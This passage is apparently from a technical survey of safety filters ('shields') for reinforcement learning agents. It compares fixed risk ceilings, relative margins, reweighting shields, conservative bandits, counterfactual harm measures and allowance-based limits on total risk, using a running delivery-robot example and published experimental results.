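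A risk-ratio margin r is stricter than a ceiling c when the risk of the safest available action is below c/r. With c = 0.05 and r = 2, the margin is stricter in the calm yard and in ordinary traffic, and looser in the emergency. Whether a relative threshold is more permissive than an absolute one depends on c, r, and how often the agent is in situations where even the safest action is risky.

Cano Córdoba also proves that the safety-ratio filter blocks no more than its rule requires. A safety-ratio margin applies to each action separately, so the filter can always tell whether an action complies. By contrast, Heck and colleagues used the example of the two rooms to show that a filter can't enforce a limit on total risk without sometimes hindering agents that are within it, because it would have to know what the agent would have done in the other room.

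### The first experiments

Jansen and colleagues tested their risk-ratio shield in Pac-Man, where the player collects dots in a maze while ghosts chase it. The player gained 10 points for each dot and 500 for clearing the maze, and lost 1 point for each step and 500 for being caught. A simple learning agent trained for 300 games in each maze. It used only the distance to the nearest dot, whether a collision was imminent and whether a ghost was one step away.

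| Maze | Ghosts | Average score without and with the shield | Games won without and with the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | −360 and 535 | 4% and 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | −196 and 254 | 4% and 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | −221 and −41 | 1% and 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | −129 and 340 | 0% and 0% |

In the largest maze, the shield greatly raised the score but produced no wins. Under these rules, a score of 340 in a lost game means the player collected more than 80 dots before a ghost caught it, so the shield only delayed capture. Computing the shield for this maze took nearly six hours on a single processor thread.

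In a second experiment, a forklift collected packages in a warehouse and had to avoid other forklifts in narrow corridors. Crowding was worst near the exit, so Jansen and colleagues applied the shield only at the crossings closest to it. The forklift completed 16% of runs with no shield, 31% with two shielded crossings and 71% with eight. Shielding more than eight made little difference. A filter may therefore need to cover only a small part of the environment.

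These experiments compared a shield with no shield. They are good evidence that filtering helped, but they don't show whether a fixed ceiling would have done better or worse.

The margin also changed during the runs. Jansen and colleagues worried that a strict shield would prevent the agent from making progress, so they loosened it when progress stopped and restored it when progress resumed, which they called iterative weakening. This needs no new calculation, because the filter stores the risk of every action and only compares it with a different limit. However, it means the win rates don't correspond to any single value of r.

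Loosening a margin because the agent is stuck can be dangerous, since the agent may be stuck for a good reason. A robot waiting for a truck to pass makes no progress, and a filter that responds by permitting more risk may send it out in front of the truck.

Iterative weakening also works poorly with the risk ratio. When the lowest risk is zero, as in the calm yard, every risky action fails the test at any positive δ, so lowering δ from 0.5 to 0.1 or 0.001 changes nothing and the robot must keep waiting. If δ reaches 0, every action passes, including one certain to cause harm.

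### Reweighting actions instead of blocking them

The rules so far divide actions into those that pass and those that don't. Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, do without this division. Their filter works on agents that choose at random according to a policy, and it makes the safer actions more likely. The new probability of an action is

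old probability × safety of the action ÷ average safety under the old policy

where an action's safety is the probability that it causes no harm. An action safer than the agent's average becomes more likely, and one less safe becomes less likely. The reference point is therefore the agent's usual behaviour and not the safest action.

The safety values come from a short program of probabilistic logical rules. In Yang and colleagues' example, a car's sensors report an obstacle ahead with probability 0.8, and accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash with probability 0.9. Accelerating therefore has a crash probability of 0.72 and a safety of 0.28. Under its original policy, the car accelerates half the time, and the filter reduces that share without ruling acceleration out.

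Suppose the delivery robot picks each of its three actions a third of the time. In the emergency, the safety values are 0.6 for waiting, 0.5 for going slowly and 0.3 for going fast. After reweighting, the robot waits 43% of the time, goes slowly 36% and goes fast 21%. In the calm yard, where all three actions are nearly safe, the probabilities hardly change.

Yang and colleagues prove that reweighting never makes a policy less safe by their measure. To get the new average safety, they divide the average of the squared safety values by the old average. The result equals the old average plus a second term, which is the variance of the safety values divided by the old average. The second term can't be negative because a variance can't be negative. For the robot in the emergency, average safety rises from 0.467 to 0.5.

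By the same formula, the filter has no effect on an agent that always takes the same action, because the variance is zero. A robot that always goes fast in the emergency will keep doing so, with a 70% chance of a collision. Yang and colleagues therefore add a penalty for unsafe policies during training. In their tests, reweighting and the penalty worked better together than either did alone.

Reweighting has an advantage in training because it is a smooth calculation, which lets the learning algorithm compute how a change in the agent's policy would affect the filtered behaviour. The agent also learns from the safety values of actions it didn't take. A filter that only rejects actions doesn't give the agent this information, which is one reason agents come to depend on the filter.

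Yang and colleagues trained agents on two grid games and a car racing game. Their agents broke the safety rules 25.7% less often than agents with a rejecting filter when the sensors were perfect, and 24.5% less often when the sensors were noisy. They also earned slightly more reward. In the racing game, the rejecting filter led to 18% more violations than using no filter, because the filter's sensors didn't account for the car's momentum and the agent relied on them completely.

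The rejecting filter in these tests rounded each sensor reading to yes or no, so it treated a 60% chance of fire as certain and a 40% chance as none. The results therefore favour using probabilities over discarding them, but the tests didn't compare reweighting with a fixed ceiling or a relative margin.

The main tests also looked only one step ahead. In one of the grid games, looking three steps ahead instead of one reduced violations by about 30%. At four steps, a single evaluation took 27 seconds, compared with 0.01 seconds at one step.

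## How the reference point and the set of options change the verdict

Because a relative margin is measured from another action, its verdict on one action can change when a different one appears or disappears.

Suppose the delivery robot is in ordinary traffic, where waiting has a risk of 0.01 and going slowly has a risk of 0.03. With a risk ratio of r = 3, the filter allows both. Now a garage door opens, and for this one step the robot could roll inside, where nothing can hit it but it can't make deliveries. The lowest available risk is now zero, so the filter blocks both waiting and going slowly, even though neither has become more dangerous. A fixed ceiling of 0.05 allows both whether the door is open or shut.

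The example only works if the door closes again after one step. Look-ahead risk is the risk of an action if the agent makes the safest choices afterwards, so waiting and going slowly might both become safer if the robot could still enter the garage later. Whether an action passes a fixed ceiling therefore depends on the options the agent will have afterwards, though not on the alternatives at the present step.

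Adding a safer option lowers the limit less under an additive margin or a safety ratio than under a risk ratio. If the new option is d less risky than the safest existing option, the limit falls by r × d under a risk ratio, by d under an additive margin and by s × d under a safety ratio. Here d is 0.01, so the risk-ratio limit falls from 0.03 to 0. An additive limit with ε = 0.05 falls only from 0.06 to 0.05, so the robot may still go slowly.

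Under all three margins, the filter blocks an action exactly when some available action is safer by more than the margin allows. Adding an option can therefore cause the filter to block an action it would otherwise allow, but never the reverse, so nobody can get a blocked action through by adding a more dangerous one.

Some fixed ceilings become relative when no action meets them. The filter in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* then finds the action whose risk is closest to the ceiling and allows every action within κ of that risk. With a ceiling of 0.05, such a filter would let the robot wait in front of the reversing truck at a risk of 0.4. If an escape route with a risk of 0.04 opened up, the filter would block waiting.

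### Should unused alternatives matter?

The case against relative margins can be set out in four steps:

1. Whether an action is acceptable does not depend on alternatives that nobody takes.
2. Under a relative margin, whether an action passes does depend on them.
3. A filter should pass an action if and only if the action is acceptable.
4. So relative margins are defective.

The second premise follows from the formulas. No real filter meets the third, but it is a fair standard for comparing rules. Most of the disagreement is about the first premise.

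Emergency medicine gives a reason to think that whether an action is acceptable can depend on options the agent doesn't take. A surgeon may reasonably perform an operation that kills 30% of patients if the patient will otherwise bleed to death. The same operation would be indefensible if a drug with a 1% risk would stop the bleeding just as well, even though a patient who has the operation never takes the drug.

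A critic can respond by narrowing the premise to say that an action's acceptability does not depend on alternatives that fail to serve its purpose. The drug still matters, because it does the same job as the operation, whereas hiding in the garage does not deliver parcels. The narrower premise still counts against relative margins, which use only the risks and so treat the drug and the garage alike. A designer could respond by counting a failed delivery as harm. If the robot is carrying insulin to a patient, hiding in a garage is not free of risk. But the designer then has to decide how many missed deliveries are as bad as a collision.

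Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argues that we can't judge whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as objectives, values or norms. For example, a polite guest may take an apple when the bowl holds two but take nothing when it holds one. This seems inconsistent until one learns that the guest follows a rule against taking the last apple. Similarly, a filter that changes its verdict when the options change has not necessarily made a mistake. The aim of avoiding needless risk explains why the filter rejects the operation when the drug is available, but not why it should reject going slowly when the robot could stay in the garage, since the robot can't deliver anything from there.

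*Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (Halpern and Leung, 2015) uses a condition of Sen's under which an option accepted from a larger set must also be accepted from any smaller set that contains it. The guest violates this condition by accepting an apple from a larger set of options and rejecting it from a smaller one. A filter with a relative margin always satisfies it, because removing other options can only raise the lowest available risk or leave it unchanged, so a permitted action stays permitted.

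The guest's choices also become consistent if the options are described more fully, since taking the last apple and taking one of two are different acts. Filters can be redescribed in the same way. An absolute threshold limits total risk, while an additive margin puts a fixed ceiling of ε on avoidable risk, the part above the lowest available. A pedestrian in the yard cares about the total risk, while someone judging the robot's decision may care more about the avoidable part.

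### Emergencies of the agent's own making

Unlike the surgeon in the example, who did not cause the bleeding, an agent may have helped cause the emergency it faces. A relative margin then permits actions that the same margin would have blocked before the emergency.

Suppose the robot stands at a gate and can take a footpath with a risk of 0.01 or a shortcut through a loading bay. The bay is safe unless the reversing truck appears, which happens one time in twenty. If it does, the robot faces the emergency from the earlier example, where even waiting has a risk of 0.4. At r = 2, the limit at the gate is 0.02, and the shortcut passes because its look-ahead risk is 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02. If the truck appears, the limit rises to 0.8, and the robot may go fast at a risk of 0.7.

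The figure of 0.02 holds only if the robot waits when it meets the truck. If it always goes fast, the risk of the shortcut is 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.035, and the filter would have blocked the shortcut at the gate. An agent rewarded for speed could learn to seek out danger, because that is where the filter lets it drive fast. If the footpath had no risk, the filter would have blocked the shortcut, so the kind of riskless option that caused trouble in the garage example would help here.

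A fixed ceiling of 0.05 also allows the shortcut, and once the truck appears, the outcome depends on the fallback. The filter in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* has no memory, so its fallback margin is the same whether the agent got into danger through carelessness or bad luck.

A surgeon who has cut an artery by mistake should still attempt the repair that gives the patient the best chance, even if its risk would have been unacceptable before the mistake. Sen (1997) notes in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* that preferences may reasonably depend on the process of choosing, including who chooses, but treating the surgeon more strictly for being at fault, by forbidding the repair, would punish the patient. So the reply from emergency medicine covers the safest action in a self-made emergency. It gives much weaker support to the rest of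 the margin, which lets the robot go fast when waiting is safer.

Halpern and Leung study a related question about people who choose by minimizing regret, the gap between what they get and what they could have got. They ask whether a person should still compare the remaining options with ones they have already given up. Their example is a student with an exam in two days, who doesn't know whether it will be hard. These payoffs satisfy their conditions:

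| Plan | Easy exam | Hard exam |
|---|---|---|
| Study both days | 0 | 10 |
| Play, then study | 4 | 4 |
| Play both days | 7 | 2 |

The student picks the plan with the smallest worst-case regret, which is the most a plan could fall short of the best one. This is 7 for studying on both days, 6 for playing and then studying, and 8 for playing on both days. So she plays on the first day and intends to study on the second. On the second day, she can no longer study on both days. If she drops that plan from the comparison, studying has a worst-case regret of 3 and playing has 2, so she plays again. If she keeps it in, studying has 6 and playing has 8, so she studies as planned.

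Halpern and Leung prove that such reversals cannot occur if the person keeps every original plan in the comparison and learns nothing new. The theorem doesn't cover the robot, which learns something new when the truck appears, but its idea partly applies. A filter that kept the footpath in the comparison would hold the limit at 0.02 and block every action in front of the truck, including waiting. The student avoids this deadlock because she ranks her remaining plans, so she always has a best one to choose. A filter could similarly permit only the safest action whenever the agent is in more danger than it would have been under the options it gave up.

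That rule would treat bad luck and carelessness alike, but look-ahead risk can separate them. The lowest risk at the gate was 0.01. Choosing the shortcut raised it to 0.02, and the truck's arrival then raised it to 0.4. The robot's choice therefore accounts for 0.01 of the increase and chance for 0.38. In other cases, an agent's choices alone could cause a similar increase. With an additive margin of 0.05, they could raise the lowest risk from 0 to 0.4 in eight permitted steps.

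### Doing nothing, or following a trusted policy

A designer can keep the verdict from depending on the whole list of options by choosing one reference in advance. The simplest is doing nothing. If the filter permits only actions whose risk is at most ε above the risk of doing nothing, each permitted action adds at most ε to the risk that already existed, provided the agent makes the safest choices afterwards.

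Using waiting as the reference point is unsafe when waiting is dangerous. Suppose a robot is in a truck's path, where waiting carries a risk of 0.4 and backing away, the safest action, carries a risk of 0.1. A margin of 0.05 above the risk of the safest action would set the limit at 0.15, which rules out waiting. The same margin above the risk of waiting would set the limit at 0.45, so the robot could stay in the truck's path.

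The reference can instead be a policy that people already trust. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that wants to try new versions of its website but can't afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any point. They treat this as a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only the reward of the one it picked. After every round t, the agent must satisfy

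total expected reward so far ≥ (1 − α) × μ₀ × t

where μ₀ is the default option's expected reward per round and α is the fraction the company can afford to lose. The permitted loss after t rounds is α × μ₀ × t.

Wu and colleagues' algorithm works much like an action filter. In each round, a standard learning method proposes the most promising option, and the algorithm cautiously estimates what the total reward would be if the agent tried it. If that total would still meet the limit, the agent tries the option. Otherwise it uses the default. Suppose the default earns 0.5 per round and α is 0.1. Each default round adds 0.05 to the margin above the limit, and trying a worthless option uses up 0.45, so nine default rounds offset one failure. Wu and colleagues prove that the limit holds in every round with high probability.

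Here past losses make the filter stricter. An agent that has wasted its budget has to return to the default, whereas the robot in the loading bay gained more freedom. The comparison is imperfect because choices in a bandit problem don't change which options come later, so a bandit agent can't leave itself with only bad options.

Later work varies both the reference and the kind of loss that counts. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) replaces the single default with a policy that can choose differently in each situation, such as a company's existing strategy. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) applies the limit to the rewards the agent actually receives instead of their expected values. In a filter, this would mean limiting the actual number of accidents rather than the expected number. Safe policy improvement uses a similar guarantee when learning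 from recorded data. With high probability, the new policy's expected reward must be no more than a fixed amount below that of the policy that produced the data.

The permitted loss can be misleading when the reward measures safety. Suppose a trusted driver completes 99% of trips without a collision, and a new system must achieve at least 90% of that rate. The system may then have a collision on 10.9% of trips, almost eleven times as many as the driver. A rule that allowed 10% more collisions than the driver has would limit them to 1.1% of trips. Any such guarantee also depends on how safe the reference is. If the reference policy has a high accident rate, the guarantee allows its replacement a high rate too, and a policy that was safe on dry roads may not be safe on ice.

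### What would have happened otherwise

The rules so far compare average results. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) instead compares what happens to a person with what would have happened to that person under a default action. An action's expected harm is the average loss compared with the default, counting the loss as zero for anyone who ends up better off.

The paper's main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Because 80% of patients survive under either treatment, a ceiling or margin on the probability of death can't distinguish them. With no treatment as the default, Treatment 1 harms nobody, because everyone who dies after it would have died anyway. Treatment 2 harms 10% of patients, because half of the people it kills would have survived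 without treatment.

Richens and colleagues also applied the measure to a statistical model of the drug aripiprazole, counting a patient as harmed if their symptoms were worse than they would have been without the drug. A dose slightly below the most effective one reduced expected harm by 90% and average benefit by only 2%.

A limit on this kind of harm restricts how much worse off an agent's actions can leave people, compared with the default. But nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated. The 10% figure assumes that whether a patient is allergic to Treatment 2 is unrelated to whether they would recover without it. The survival rates alone are compatible with any figure from 0 to 20%, so a filter would need a causal model of who reacts and why.

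Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, object to using no treatment as the default, since a doctor who treated nobody would then harm nobody. They compare each action with all the alternatives and count an outcome as harm only if it falls below a default level of well-being. They set that level at being cured, and find that Treatment 1 harms the 16% of patients who die after it but would have survived Treatment 2, while Treatment 2 harms all of the 20% it kills. Their measure therefore depends again on which treatments are available, since Treatment 1 would harm nobody if Treatment 2 did not exist.

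Richens and colleagues reply that the default doesn't have to be inaction. If guidelines require Treatment 1, giving it is the natural default for judging a doctor who withholds it, and withholding it then causes an expected harm of 0.3 in their model. A passing stranger has no such duty, so the stranger's default is not to treat. They also object that Beckers and colleagues compare each patient's outcome with the best treatment for that patient in hindsight, which a doctor often can't know in advance.

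A designer who uses a default level of well-being instead of a default action must still choose that level. In *Quantifying Harm*, a patient can take a drug that gives a well-being of 0.5, or have surgery that gives 1 but kills with probability p. If the default level is 1, the drug causes a harm of 0.5 and surgery an expected harm of p, so surgery is less harmful whenever p is below 0.5. If the patient has grown used to the drug and the default level is 0.5, the drug causes no harm and surgery causes an expected harm of 0.5 × p. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, acknowledges that the verdict depends heavily on this choice. A low default can make a dangerous action look harmless, because people who were already badly off have little left to lose by this measure.

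### The best option by reward

A filter can also use the action with the highest expected reward as its reference point. In *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020) developed a learning method that finds a set of treatments with nearly the best expected results for each patient's condition. A clinician then chooses among them, considering factors that the reward leaves out, such as side effects or the patient's preferences.

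This kind of rule limits how much reward the agent can lose, which limits harm only if the reward measures harm. If the reward is 1 for survival and 0 for death, and an action must achieve at least 95% of the best expected reward, the rule is a safety-ratio margin with s = 0.95. If the reward is the number of parcels delivered, the reference may be the most dangerous action available. Suppose the robot in ordinary traffic can deliver ten parcels an hour by going fast, nine by going slowly and none by waiting. A rule that requires 80% of the best reward allows going fast, at a risk of 0.2, and blocks waiting.

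However, a useless option can't affect this rule, because it never has the highest reward. A designer could therefore use reward to decide which alternatives count, then apply a risk margin to them. With r = 2, the safest useful action in ordinary traffic is going slowly, so the limit is 0.06. The robot may wait or go slowly but not go fast, and opening the garage door doesn't change that.

In front of the truck, the same method excludes waiting from the comparison, even though the robot should stop. The safest useful action is then going slowly, with a risk of 0.5, and an additive margin of 0.05 lets the robot drive on. The designer could include waiting whenever every useful action is too dangerous, but would then need a fixed ceiling again to decide what is too dangerous.

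## How permitted risks add up over many actions

Suppose an agent could wait safely at every step but instead takes 25 actions, each with an independent 0.1 chance of immediate harm. It avoids harm all 25 times with probability 0.9²⁵, or about 0.07, so its total risk, the probability that it comes to harm at some point in the run, is about 0.93. A filter with a ceiling of 0.1 passes every action, as does one with an additive margin of 0.1. An owner who wants at most one run in ten to end in harm needs more than a threshold on single actions.

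Multiplying each action's chance of avoiding harm is valid only when the risks are independent. Many actions, like the robot's shortcut through the loading bay, do no immediate harm but make later harm harder to avoid. A more general formula covers both independent risks and actions of this kind.

### The excess over the safest action

Write m(x) for the lowest risk available in state x. The excess of an action is the amount by which its risk is above that:

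excess(x, a) = risk(x, a) − m(x)

For any agent,

total risk = m(start) + the expected sum of the excesses of its actions

This follows from how the lowest risk m changes during the run. The look-ahead risk of an action is the average of m over the states it might lead to, so taking the action raises m on average by the action's excess. Over the whole run, m rises on average by the expected sum of the excesses. At the end, m is 1 if the agent has come to harm and 0 if it hasn't, so its average is the probability of harm. Heck and colleagues use the same cancellation of intermediate values in a proof about one of their shields.

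At the gate, the lowest risk was 0.01 and the shortcut's risk was 0.02, so the shortcut had an excess of 0.01. The truck appears one time in twenty, and going fast then has an excess of 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3, which adds 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.015 on average. Adding the lowest risk at the gate to these two excesses gives 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.015 = 0.035, which matches the direct calculation. For the agent with 25 actions, every excess is 0.1, but the agent takes each action only if it has survived the earlier ones, so the expected sum is 0.1 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9²⁴), which is again 0.93.

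The formula requires counting each action's risk to the end of the run. If the filter looks only ten steps ahead of the agent's current step, each new step brings in dangers that the earlier estimates left out, and the sum is no longer correct.

Total risk is absolute, but the agent's choices affect it only through a relative quantity: how much riskier each action is than the safest one available. The agent can't control the first term, m(start), so no filter can enforce a total limit below it.

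### What each rule guarantees over T actions

Under an additive margin, each of T actions has an excess of at most ε, so

total risk ≤ m(start) + T × ε

For the 25 actions with ε = 0.1, this bound is 2.5, which is no limit on a probability, while the true figure was 0.93. The bound is exact when danger builds up before any harm occurs. For example, if a robot drives out onto a thawing lake, each metre might raise its lowest possible chance of falling through by 0.05. A filter with a margin of 0.05 would allow every metre, and after twenty metres the robot would be certain to fall through.

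A safety-ratio margin lets each action reduce the best available probability of staying safe to s times its value, on average. After T actions,

1 − total risk ≥ sᵀ × (1 − m(start))

With a ratio s of 0.99 at each step, the guaranteed probability of staying safe for 100 steps can fall to 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, so a robot that could have been perfectly safe may come to harm in 63% of runs. To guarantee a safety probability of 0.95 over the same 100 steps, the designer would have to set s to about 0.9995, or use an additive margin ε of 0.0005.

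By the same reasoning, a risk-ratio margin allows a total risk of at most rᵀ × m(start). If m(start), the lowest risk at the start, is zero, the total stays at zero, which is the collapse Heck and colleagues observed in their experiments. If m(start) is one in a thousand and r = 2, the bound exceeds 1 after ten actions.

A fixed ceiling also gives a bound if the fallback is the safest available action. A passed action has an excess of at most c and the fallback has none, so the total risk is at most m(start) + T × c. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) builds on this kind of sum by giving each step its own ceiling, with the ceilings adding up to no more than the total risk limit. For a run of T steps, each ceiling can be the limit divided by T. For a run of unlimited length, the ceilings can shrink, for example from 0.05 to 0.025 to 0.0125 and so on for a limit of 0.1. When an action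 exceeds its ceiling, a backup policy trained to minimize the probability of harm acts instead.

If the agent could start with no risk and the backup policy always picks the safest action, the formula shows that the total stays within the limit. Otherwise, the designer first has to subtract the lowest risk at the start. In Goodall and Belardinelli's framework, the guarantee holds from the beginning of training if the designer knows the environment's probabilities exactly. If the agent estimates them from experience, the guarantee is statistical. If it learns the risks directly without a model, the guarantee depends on its risk estimates converging.

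Ceilings set in advance don't depend on how much risk the agent has already taken. If a total limit of 0.1 is split evenly over 100 steps, each step's ceiling is 0.001. A robot that waits for 99 steps can't then take a single action with a risk of 0.05, although its whole run would have been well within the limit.

### Keeping a running tally

A filter can instead track how much risk the agent has taken so far. Heck and colleagues give an example with three decisions. In a version of it with the delivery robot, the robot has to cross three roads. At each of the first two, it can cross at the lights without risk or cut across the traffic with a 0.1 chance of a collision. The third road has no lights, so the robot has to cut across.

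The lowest achievable risk is therefore 0.1. Cutting across either the first or the second road has a look-ahead risk of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. A ceiling of 0.2 allows both choices, and so does a risk ratio of 2, which sets the same limit. If the robot cuts across all three roads, its total risk is 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271.

Suppose the owner wants the total risk to be at most 0.2. At the second road, the risks ahead are the same whether the robot cut across the first road or waited for the lights. The filter still has to treat the two cases differently, so it needs a record of the robot's earlier choices.

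The record can be a single number, the sum of the excesses so far, each multiplied by the probability that the run gets that far. A limit of 0.2 leaves 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 for excesses. Cutting across the first road uses 0.09, so the filter permits it. Cutting across the second road would add 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.081 and bring the sum to 0.171, so the filter blocks it and the robot waits for the lights. The total risk is 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19. The robot could use almost all of the remaining 0.01 by choosing at random to cut across the second road 12% of the time, which would add 0.12 × 0.081 ≈ 0.0097.

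A total limit counts the danger of the first road even after a robot has crossed it safely, because the limit applies to all runs, including those that ended at that road. An owner who sends out 1,000 robots can expect 271 collisions if they cut across every road and 190 if the filter stops them at the second. A driver on the second road, however, has no reason to care how the robot crossed the first.

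### Why no filter can do everything

The tally stayed within the limit because every robot that survived the first road reached the second with the same history. If the robot tosses a coin at the first road and always cuts across the second, there are two histories, one for each side of the coin. The tally is 0.0855 in one and 0.09 in the other, so the filter never blocks anything, but the total risk is about 0.23. Each tally leaves out the risk the robot would have taken if the coin had landed the other way.

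In the two-room example, a coin decides which deadly door the agent can reach, and the total limit is 0.5. Using a deadly door has an excess of 1, and the agent had a 0.5 chance of being in that room, so the tally is 0.5, which does not exceed the limit, and the filter allows the door. The same is true in the other room, so an agent that always picks the deadly door gets past the filter and is certain to die.

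Tracking risk more carefully can't solve the problem. Heck and colleagues used the two rooms to prove that no filter can both keep every agent within the limit and avoid interfering with agents already within it.

The same argument works for any limit strictly between 0 and 1 if a lottery comes before the coin toss. For a limit of 0.1, the lottery could give the agent a 0.05 probability of immediate harm, a 0.85 probability of reaching safety, and a 0.1 probability of facing the coin toss. An agent that uses one deadly door then has a total risk of 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.1, and an agent that uses both has a total risk of 0.15.

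The proof applies to filters that use only the agent's history and its current choice. Whether an agent stays within a limit on total risk depends on what it would do in every situation that could arise by chance, and a single run includes only a few of those situations.

### Three compromises

A filter has no record of the branches a run did not take, so it has to assume something about them. Heck and colleagues call the running tally an optimistic shield because it assumes that the agent makes the safest choices on all of those branches. The shield never hinders an agent that is within the limit, but it guarantees only that the choices in any one run could have come from such an agent.

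Their pessimistic shield assumes the riskiest choices on the other branches. It blocks risky actions until the agent's choices have reduced the risk, compared with the riskiest possible behaviour, by enough to make up for whatever might happen on those branches. On the three roads, the riskiest behaviour has a total risk of 0.271, so under a limit of 0.2 the robot must first reduce that total by at least 0.071. The shield makes it wait for the lights at the first road, which lowers the riskiest possible total by 0.081, to 0.19. The robot may then cut across the second road. The total risk is 0.19, as with the tally, but the robot takes the optional risk at the second road instead of the first.

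A pessimistic shield keeps every agent within the limit, but often far below it. In the two rooms, it blocks both deadly doors because it evaluates each one as if the agent would also use the other. The total risk is zero, although the designer was willing to accept 0.5.

The third approach builds a list of permissions. The filter starts by permitting only the safest actions. It then goes through a log of the agent's choices, each with the history that led to it, and permits a choice only if an agent that exploited every permission on the list, including the new one, would stay within the limit. In the two rooms, the filter permits whichever deadly door appears first in the log and refuses the other. With enough data, the list approaches a point where any further permission would break the limit. The final list depends on the order of the log, since an early permission of little use can rule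 out a more useful one later.

Heck and colleagues describe an offline version of the filter, which learns from an existing log, and an online version, which learns while the agent is working. The online filter blocks a risky choice the first time it comes up and can permit it only from the next run onwards. This delay is necessary because a filter that updated its list of permitted choices during a run could permit the deadly door in whichever room the agent entered, since the list would still be empty. Each resulting list would be safe by itself, but the agent would be certain to die. If the filter fixes the list before the coin lands, at most one of the doors can be on it.

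### Results on the power-management task

Heck and colleagues tested these filters on the same four tasks as the margins and the zero-risk shield. Each task had agents trained for reward or for caution, and one that acted at random. In the power-management task, an agent tries to serve as many requests as possible before its battery runs out. Without a filter, the reward-only agent had a 0.479 probability of reaching a bad state. These are its results under a total risk limit of 0.05.

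| Filter | Probability of harm | Choices let through |
|---|---|---|
| Additive margin | 0.479 | 100% |
| Zero-risk shield | 0 | 77% |
| Pessimistic shield (simulated) | 0 | 77% |
| Optimistic shield (simulated) | 0.161 | about 100% |
| Permissions built online (simulated) | 0.047 | 84% |
| Permissions built offline | 0.050 | 85% |
| Permissions built offline, ignoring history | 0.044 | 84% |

The additive margin had no effect. The zero-risk shield blocked almost a quarter of the agent's choices, preventing harm that the designer was willing to accept. The filters with permissions let the risk rise almost to the limit and allowed more of the agent's choices, but only by seven or eight percentage points.

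The simulated figures are not quite comparable with the exact ones. Heck and colleagues simulated 50-step runs for the optimistic and pessimistic shields and for the online filter, which changes from one run to the next. They calculated the probability of harm exactly for the rest. The optimistic shield let almost everything through, so its true probability of harm should be close to the unfiltered 0.479. The simulation gave 0.161, probably because much of the harm comes after step 50. The offline filter's 0.050 is exact, so it is the better evidence that permissions can keep an agent within the limit.

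The benefit varied widely between tasks. For the reward-only drone with a limit of 0.2, the offline filter let through 66% of choices, compared with 21% for the zero-risk shield. For a drone that acted at random, the filter let through 72%, no more than the zero-risk shield, at every limit. An agent that acts at random rarely repeats a history, so it can seldom use permissions tied to particular histories. An additive margin let through 84% of the random drone's choices with a 0.052 probability of harm, which happened to meet the limit of 0.2 but exceeded the stricter limits of 0.01 and 0.05.

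Permissions that depend only on the current state apply more widely and take less memory than those that depend on history. They did about as well in the power-management task, but for the reward-only drone at a limit of 0.2, they allowed only 24% of choices. Neither kind needed much computing time or memory. The online filter handled at least 700 choices per second, and no filter added more than 500 megabytes of memory.

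### Making the remaining allowance part of the state

The filters so far have to guess or learn what an agent would do on other branches. A newer approach requires the agent to declare it. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add a number q to each state, the total risk that the agent may still take from there. At the start, q is the total risk limit. Whenever the agent chooses an action, it also chooses the allowance it will have in each state that might come next. The filter enforces two conditions:

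- the sum, over all y, of P(y | x, a) × allowance(y) is at most q
- allowance(y) is at least m(y) for every next state y

The first condition means the allowance cannot grow on average. The second requires the allowance in a bad state to be 1, because the lowest risk in that state is 1. If the total limit is 0.2, the average allowance never exceeds 0.2, so at most 20% of runs can end in a bad state.

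In the three-road example, the robot starts with an allowance of 0.2. If it cuts across the first road, it has a 0.1 chance of a collision, and a collision requires an allowance of 1. The allowance q for the second road must therefore satisfy 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × q ≤ 0.2, so it can be at most 0.111. Cutting across the second road requires an allowance of 0.19, so the filter blocks it. If the robot waits for the lights at the first road, it keeps its full allowance of 0.2 and may cut across the second.

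In the two-room example, the agent has to divide its allowance before the coin lands. Using the deadly door in the first room requires an allowance of 1 there, which leaves 0 for the second room. An agent that prefers the second room's deadly door can do the reverse. Every agent within the limit can find a suitable division, and no agent can use both doors. This doesn't contradict Heck and colleagues' theorem, because the declaration gives the filter information about the branch the run doesn't take. The filter doesn't have to trust the declaration, because it enforces the declared division.

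The drawback is that the agent must be able to make such declarations, so a designer can't put this filter around a finished agent that outputs only actions. Learning also becomes harder, because the agent has to learn how to divide its allowance as well as how to act.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that any policy the agent learns in this enlarged model stays within the total limit, both during and after training. If the lowest risks are exact, the best policy in the enlarged model earns as much reward as the best policy within the limit in the original one. The proof requires that the model is correct about everything relevant to safety and that the computed lowest risks are never too low. For a run of unlimited length, the usual step-by-step calculation rises toward the true values, so stopping it early underestimates them. The researchers used a method that also computes an upper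 bound.

The filter was tested on simulated tasks, including getting past a stretch of lava and playing a version of Pac-Man, with limits between 0.001 and 0.05. The filter's model of Pac-Man left out the coins but still had more than 100,000 states. The filtered agents stayed within the limit throughout training and earned nearly the maximum reward in the four tasks set on simple grids. They usually learned slightly more slowly than an unfiltered agent, and much more slowly in the lava tasks, where the unfiltered agent immediately took the direct and dangerous route. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, two standard methods that build the limit into the learning algorithm, appeared to learn the limit, but neither earned a good reward in every task.

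### Allowances without a known model

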